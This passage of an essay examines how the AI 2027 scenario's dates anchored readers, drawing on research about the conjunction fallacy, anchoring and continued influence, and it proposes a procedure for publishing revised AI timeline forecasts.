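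Detail adds to the problem because people often judge a story to be more likely than one of the events in it. This breaks what Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, call perhaps the simplest law of probability. *Conjunction Fallacy*, an essay on their work, describes an experiment with 115 professional analysts at a 1982 forecasting congress. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability of both that suspension and a Russian invasion of Poland. The typical estimates were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events.

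The second group's response was partly reasonable, since the mention of Poland reminded them of a way that relations might collapse. AI 2027 can legitimately raise a reader's estimate in the same way, by describing a route to superintelligence that they hadn't considered. But the reader should then look for other routes too, including slower ones.

Stories written one step at a time have a further bias towards early dates. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote AI 2027 this way, period by period. Suppose a story has ten steps, and each has a 10% chance of a six-month delay (invented figures). No delay is the most likely outcome at every step, so the author writes a story without any. But the chance of getting through all ten steps without a delay is only 35%, and the median outcome is one delay, so the story ends six months ahead of the median.

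Finally, people may go on using a claim after learning that it was wrong, which psychologists call the continued-influence effect. *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures* describes the usual test. People read 10 to 15 statements about an unfolding event, such as a warehouse fire. An early statement suggests that carelessly stored flammable materials caused the fire, and a later one corrects this. When people answer questions about the fire, many still draw on the original explanation. This happens even to people who remember the correction or were warned about the effect in advance.

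The size of the effect varies widely. *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?* tested a plain correction against ones that also blamed the false claim on an error or a lie. In the warehouse story, 65% of people who got the plain correction acknowledged it but still used the false claim at least once. The figure was 81% for those told the claim was an error and 50% for those told it was a lie. In a second story, about a van crash, the corresponding figures were 22%, 25% and 18%. *Did he or didn't he?* reported three experiments that retracted damaging claims about a man called John, and found mixed evidence of a lasting influence.

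#### Do experts have the same problem?

Expertise doesn't seem to protect people from the first three effects. The analysts at the congress were professional forecasters, and Tversky and Kahneman found that experts violated the rule as well as lay people. *Are quality assessments in science affected by anchoring effects?* reviews earlier research that found anchoring in legal judgments, and in real-world settings as well as laboratories.

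Lifland worked on a scenario set in 2027 while his own median forecast for AGI stayed years later, so an expert can clearly work on a scenario without adopting its date as a forecast. But his median also fell from 2038 to 2031 between January 2024 and April 2025, while the team was writing. He gave good reasons for part of the drop, such as the results of early timelines models. He had forgotten why he moved from 2038 to 2035, but wrote on the AI Futures Project's blog that it was at least partly from spending time around people with shorter timelines.

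The retraction experiments apply less well to AI 2027. Participants in those experiments learn from a correction that something in a story about a warehouse fire didn't happen, but no revision of AI 2027 ruled out 2027. Readers who still had that year in mind after January 2026 were right to treat it as possible, and were wrong only if they gave it too much weight. Expert readers also see many other forecasts, while participants in the experiments have only the story. The best reason to worry about experts is therefore that they may be influenced too much by the number they start from and the one future they have pictured in detail.

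### What the authors did

Kokotajlo and colleagues left the text of AI 2027 in place. This was the right decision, because a scenario that changes with its authors' opinions can't be graded, and the project did grade its predictions for 2025. Leaving the text in place also means every new reader sees the original dates first.

The November 2025 foreword note tells those readers that the authors' medians were later than 2027, but it came more than seven months after publication, when most of the early readers had gone. Its link to the authors' latest forecasts also went out of date. The link still led to the January 2026 forecasts after the site's menu listed *AI 2040*, which came out in July. Anyone who followed it then would have missed at least the April update and come away with a date about a year and a half too late.

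The project had a similar difficulty with its January 2026 post correcting the newspapers. A notice at the top now links to the April forecasts, which the authors replaced in August and again in November. Notices that link to the next update go out of date as soon as another appears. If every old page linked instead to a single page that always held the current forecast, the authors would have to maintain only that page.

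Changing the model's default display from Lifland's parameters to Kokotajlo's removed one source of confusion, but the underlying problem is that the site still opens with one person's numbers. Showing both forecasters' numbers side by side at the start would make it harder for a journalist to pick the wrong ones.

The regular updates probably helped most. Someone who followed all of them would have seen the medians move later, then earlier twice, with reasons given each time, and would have found it hard to treat any one median as final. But few people follow a forecasting blog that closely, and each update gives occasional readers another number to anchor on.

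Some critics doubted that disclaimers could ever be enough. In a discussion of AI 2027 with Lifland, one argued that its specific months, graphs and many pages of supporting research looked so precise that they contradicted its plentiful warnings about uncertainty. Lifland disagreed about how much the research was worth, but conceded that the team should probably have made its uncertainty clearer at launch or taken the time to set the story's events later. He had also hesitated over stronger disclaimers because he feared ordinary readers would take them to mean the forecast was useless.

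#### Spreading scenarios over several dates

In November 2025 Kokotajlo described a more ambitious remedy. The team was working on a scenario called "AI 2032", about as large as AI 2027 and set around Lifland's median, and wanted to eventually offer several big scenarios at once. That would have given readers a second future to imagine in the same detail, which Carroll's experiment suggests is more useful than a footnote.

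The next scenario from the AI Futures Project, *AI 2040: Plan A*, is a recommendation, so it only partly serves as a revision of *AI 2027*. Most of the story describes what happens when governments prevent superintelligence from arriving in 2030. The title may even create a new anchor, because someone who sees "AI 2027" and "AI 2040" in the same menu could easily conclude that the authors have moved their prediction by thirteen years.

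The time it takes to write a scenario is a real obstacle. According to the project's announcement, *AI 2040* took up most of the team's time for a year, and they were unsure about starting another scenario of that size. The two endings of *AI 2027* reach superintelligence within four months of each other, so neither describes a much later arrival. The team has therefore published two long scenarios without giving readers a detailed forecast in which AI arrives late.

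### Should they have changed the title?

While the authors were adding their note in November 2025, a reader urged them to rename the scenario too. The reader worried that many people judge public figures by an outdated idea of what they think. When those people learned that the authors expected later dates, they would assume the authors had quietly changed their predictions to fit the evidence. A conspicuous change of title, perhaps to a conditional one such as "if AI arrived in 2027", would make this harder to believe. Some would gloat that the authors had backed down, but the reader thought the authors would gain credibility in the long run. The title should also summarise the message as well as possible, because it is what most people remember.

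Kokotajlo shared the worry but disliked the idea of renaming the scenario. It seemed to him a lot of trouble just to repeat something the authors had said from the beginning, and they couldn't keep changing one story to match their current views. He preferred to explain the forecasts better and publish more scenarios, though he acknowledged that they might have to rename the original.

People also disagreed about whether the title had been a mistake in the first place. One critic thought it would attract attention in 2025 but lose credibility in 2027, hurting other people working on AI risk. Someone else answered that anyone who believes timelines are that short should say so loudly, both to create urgency and to be held to account if they are wrong. A third person expected the title to matter little. If AI had obviously transformed things by the end of 2027, nobody would hold the title against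 its authors, and if it hadn't, calling the scenario "AI 2029" wouldn't have spared them criticism.

The team had surveyed people on possible names. Kokotajlo's first choice had been "What 2027 Looks Like" and his second "Crunchtime 2027". Looking back, he thought only his third choice, "What Superintelligence Looks Like", would have been better than "AI 2027". But its proposed web address still contained the year, and a commenter pointed out that the scenario spends only about seven paragraphs on what superintelligence looks like.

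Transformer's *The worst (and funniest) AI takes of 2025* supports the critics on one point. It mocked the scenario by listing 2027, 2028 and 2030 in turn, and said the scenario's title had suggested a clear takeaway. It also quoted an OpenAI employee who was baffled by Kokotajlo's statement that the authors' timelines were already longer than 2027 when they published. If people who write about AI for a living found the statement surprising, readers hadn't taken in the authors' earlier explanations.

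The forecast changes in 2026 are a reason not to change the *year* in the title. If the authors had renamed the scenario "AI 2030" in November 2025 to match Kokotajlo's median, they would have faced the same argument again within months, as his forecasts moved back towards the original date. Changing the title to follow the median would have made them look much less steady than keeping the old title with a dated notice. The conditional title is a better proposal because it would have stayed accurate through every revision. However, it would have been less memorable, and the authors would have needed to choose it before publication, since "AI 2027" was already in wide use by late 2025.

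### When the revision becomes the anchor

Readers can anchor on a revised date as easily as on the original. For example, on 12 October 2026, Voss (2026) reported in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*, on the site Auton AI News, that in January 2026 Kokotajlo had moved his median for AGI from 2027 to 2034.

Kokotajlo's median in January was December 2030. The 2034 date came from the newspaper stories that had mistaken a model's output for his personal view, and it referred to superintelligence. The article's text uses 2034 for AGI in one place and for superintelligence in another. It also puts autonomous coding in the early 2030s, though his median for the Automated Coder had been November 2027 since August. By then the authors had published two updates in the opposite direction, and they published a third less than a month later.

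The article includes a benchmark score from September 2026, so its writer was following recent developments in AI and still missed both updates. One article on a small site can't show how common this was, but the retraction experiments give reason to expect such misses when quieter corrections follow a memorable one.

People also drew policy conclusions from the delay. *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, by Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticised claims about AI, treated the later dates as confirmation that American policy rested on a fantasy. When the scenario came out, Marcus had fairly pointed out that the future would probably not unfold as it described, which is true of any story with that many details. But a low probability for the exact story is little evidence about when AGI will arrive. He went on to declare that AGI would not arrive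 in President Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029, and that it had never been going to.

Marcus's conclusion is far more confident than anything the authors had said about 2027, and it rests partly on a change of mind by forecasters whose work he had called fiction. In November 2026, they gave AGI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. A policymaker who had adopted Marcus's conclusion would also need correcting, by people Marcus had given them reasons to distrust. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, was among those who had noticed the delay. According to Transformer, he wrote in December 2025 that "timelines keep expanding", but the authors' timelines stopped lengthening the next month.

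### Does "in 2027 After All" help?

Lifland and colleagues titled their November post "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". This was a good headline for someone who still believed in 2034, because it names a year, can't be mistaken for a routine update, and shows which way the forecast moved even to people who read no further. The post's authors all thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, so the headline didn't exaggerate their confidence in that milestone by much.

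The headline leaves out the assumption that nobody deliberately slows AI down, which is awkward in a post that calls for a pause. If governments paused AI development, as the authors wanted, and 2027 passed without an intelligence explosion, the headline would look like a failed prediction. "Intelligence explosion" is also vaguer than the milestone they forecast, and at least one critic summarised the post as predicting superintelligence in 2027.

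The words "After All" are the worst part because they suggest that the scenario was right and the authors should have stuck to it, but the November forecast relies mainly on METR's estimate, not on the April 2025 argument. A reader who thinks the old argument has been vindicated will expect the scenario's other details to come true too, and will be slower to update if METR revises its estimate. Those who never stopped thinking about 2027 may draw the bad lesson that they were right to ignore the revisions.

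The post says it was published in a hurry because the subject was urgent, and it warns of possible mistakes in the modelling. Given that, an alarming headline was reasonable, but a better one would have been "AI will probably take over AI research in 2027 if nobody slows it down". It is about as short and just as alarming, and it would still be accurate if AI development were paused.

### How other scenario writers have handled revisions

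*The Limits to Growth* is probably the closest precedent. Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows and two colleagues published it in 1972 for the Club of Rome, a group concerned with global problems. They used a computer model of population, industry, food, resources and pollution to explore what might happen by 2100. The book was much more cautious about dates than AI 2027 is. They left the vertical scales off their main graphs and kept the time axis vague so that readers would look at the shapes of the curves.

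Critics found dates in the book anyway. One table gave the number of years known reserves would last if consumption kept growing, which was 9 for gold and 20 for oil. With reserves five times as large, the next column gave 29 and 50 years. In 1989 an article in Forbes reported the shorter figures as failed predictions, with gold running out by 1981 and oil by 1992. Keeping the main forecast vague therefore didn't prevent this criticism, because readers who want a date will take one from elsewhere in the text.

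The later editions of *The Limits to Growth*, in 1992 and 2004, kept the same basic model and updated it with new data. The 1992 edition reprinted the three main conclusions from 1972 and then rewrote each in stronger terms, because its authors thought humanity had already exceeded some of the limits. Readers could see which conclusions had survived and how they had changed. The AI 2027 authors haven't yet published a comparison like this in one place.

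The books also tested the effect of timing. The 1972 edition ran the same stabilising policies from 1975 and from 2000, and the 2004 edition compared a start in 2002 with one twenty years earlier. This kind of branch takes little work because only the starting year changes, and it shows readers the effect of a delay. But twenty years between editions is far too slow for AI, where the AI 2027 authors' median forecasts moved by years within months.

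#### Several scenarios at once

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, avoided relying on a single story by publishing five scenarios together. Its team started with 25 factors that could change important decisions about AI. The team kept nine that were reasonably independent of one another, such as whether AI speeds up AI research at least threefold, whether a reliable alignment method exists, and whether at least twenty countries sign a binding agreement.

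They treated each of the nine factors as either true or false, which gives 512 possible worlds. They then threw out combinations that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. For instance, they assumed that the United States and China wouldn't enter an all-out race unless AI had automated research, which alone rules out 128 combinations, a quarter of the total. They grouped the rest into about ten types of future and chose from those, with help from outside experts.

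A set of scenarios like this is easier to revise. When the evidence changes, the authors can call one scenario more likely and another less likely without rewriting either. The project also isn't named after a single year. But readers have to keep several futures in mind, and many will remember only the one they already believed in. Five scenarios are also less likely than one gripping story to reach a vice president.

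Readers may also assume that the scenarios are equally likely, which the method doesn't support. The team left out worlds where anyone can download powerful models and no large-scale misuse follows. It considered those worlds plausible but thought misuse mattered more for policy. Because the scenarios were chosen to cover what policymakers should think about, counting them doesn't give a meaningful estimate of probability.

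The nine factors don't include the arrival date or the length of takeoff. The team considered a sudden takeoff, in which AI goes from doing half of AI research to being superintelligent within a month, but dropped it because they thought its main effect would be a higher risk of misalignment. That may be sensible for a general guide to AI policy, but it makes the set less useful for testing a strategy drawn from AI 2027, since the value of a lead over China depends heavily on how long takeoff lasts. A set built for that purpose would have to vary both the arrival date and the length of takeoff.

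### A procedure for the next revision

Authors who expect to change their forecast again could combine the practices that worked best in these cases into six steps and follow them each time they revise it.

1. Keep the old version at its old address, unaltered, with a dated notice above the title. Link the notice to one permanent page with the current forecast, so that old notices don't go stale.

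2. Compare like with like. Give the old and new forecasts for the same milestone, from the same person, using the same statistic and the same assumptions about slowdowns. If the milestone has changed, forecast the old one a final time alongside the new one, so that readers can connect the two series. The AI 2027 authors could have done this in November by including medians for the Automated Coder.

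3. Give the cause, and separate corrected mistakes from new evidence. The psychologists Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert found in 1994 that a correction to the warehouse story worked better when it supplied another cause for the fire. Telling readers that 2027 was only the most likely year takes something away without putting anything in its place. A new date with a reason behind it gives them something else to remember.

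4. Restate every strategic conclusion and say whether it still holds, has weakened or has become more urgent. Most readers care about the date because of what they would do about it. If the authors skip this step, readers will do it themselves, and some will decide that a delay of three years refutes everything.

5. Publish an earlier and a later branch. A few pages each would do, provided that they are as concrete as the original and explain which events change. The later branch doesn't need to match a particular percentile. Lifland's 90th percentile for the Automated Coder in August was October 2070, which is no use to anyone making policy now. The mid-2030s would be a better choice, because by then China might have its own advanced chip industry and the advice on export controls could reverse.

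6. Correct as loudly in both directions. The authors can't control newspapers, but they can control their own headlines. They announced the return to 2027 with the year in the title, while the post explaining how far their dates had slipped had the title "Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027". Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved about two and a half years later by that point, which was at least as newsworthy. A simple test is whether they would use the same kind of headline for an equally large move the other way.

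One argument against the sixth step is that warnings deserve more publicity than reassurances, because a government that wrongly expects AI to arrive late may have no time to recover, while one that wrongly expects it early has mostly wasted money and patience. But if forecasters publicize their revisions only when their dates move earlier, people will learn to discount them, and the next warning will achieve less.

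Here is how a notice above AI 2027 might have read in November 2026. The forecasts in it are real, but the wording, the two branches and the review date are invented.

> We published this scenario on 3 April 2025 and revised our timeline forecast on 10 November 2026, leaving the scenario's text unchanged. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. He now thinks one will probably arrive in 2027. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. He changed his forecast because of new evidence from METR, which estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before and guesses that AI causes most of the present acceleration. Under our August model, a speedup this large had less than a 4% chance, and we don't yet know why the model was wrong. The earlier date gives companies less time to protect their model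 weights. We now recommend an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. We are also reviewing our claim that the first developer gains a decisive advantage, because it depends on how long takeoff lasts. The same story can be read with the superhuman AI researcher arriving in early 2027 or in 2035. We will review this notice in February 2027.

The notice is short enough to read before the story, and Voss could have learned from a similar one after the August update that the forecast had changed. The authors could test for very little money whether it would work on most readers. They could show the scenario to a few hundred people, half with the present foreword and half with a notice like this one, and ask everyone a week later what the authors now expect and why. If many people in the second group still gave the wrong milestone, or thought the original argument had turned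 out to be right, the authors could rewrite the notice before the next revision.
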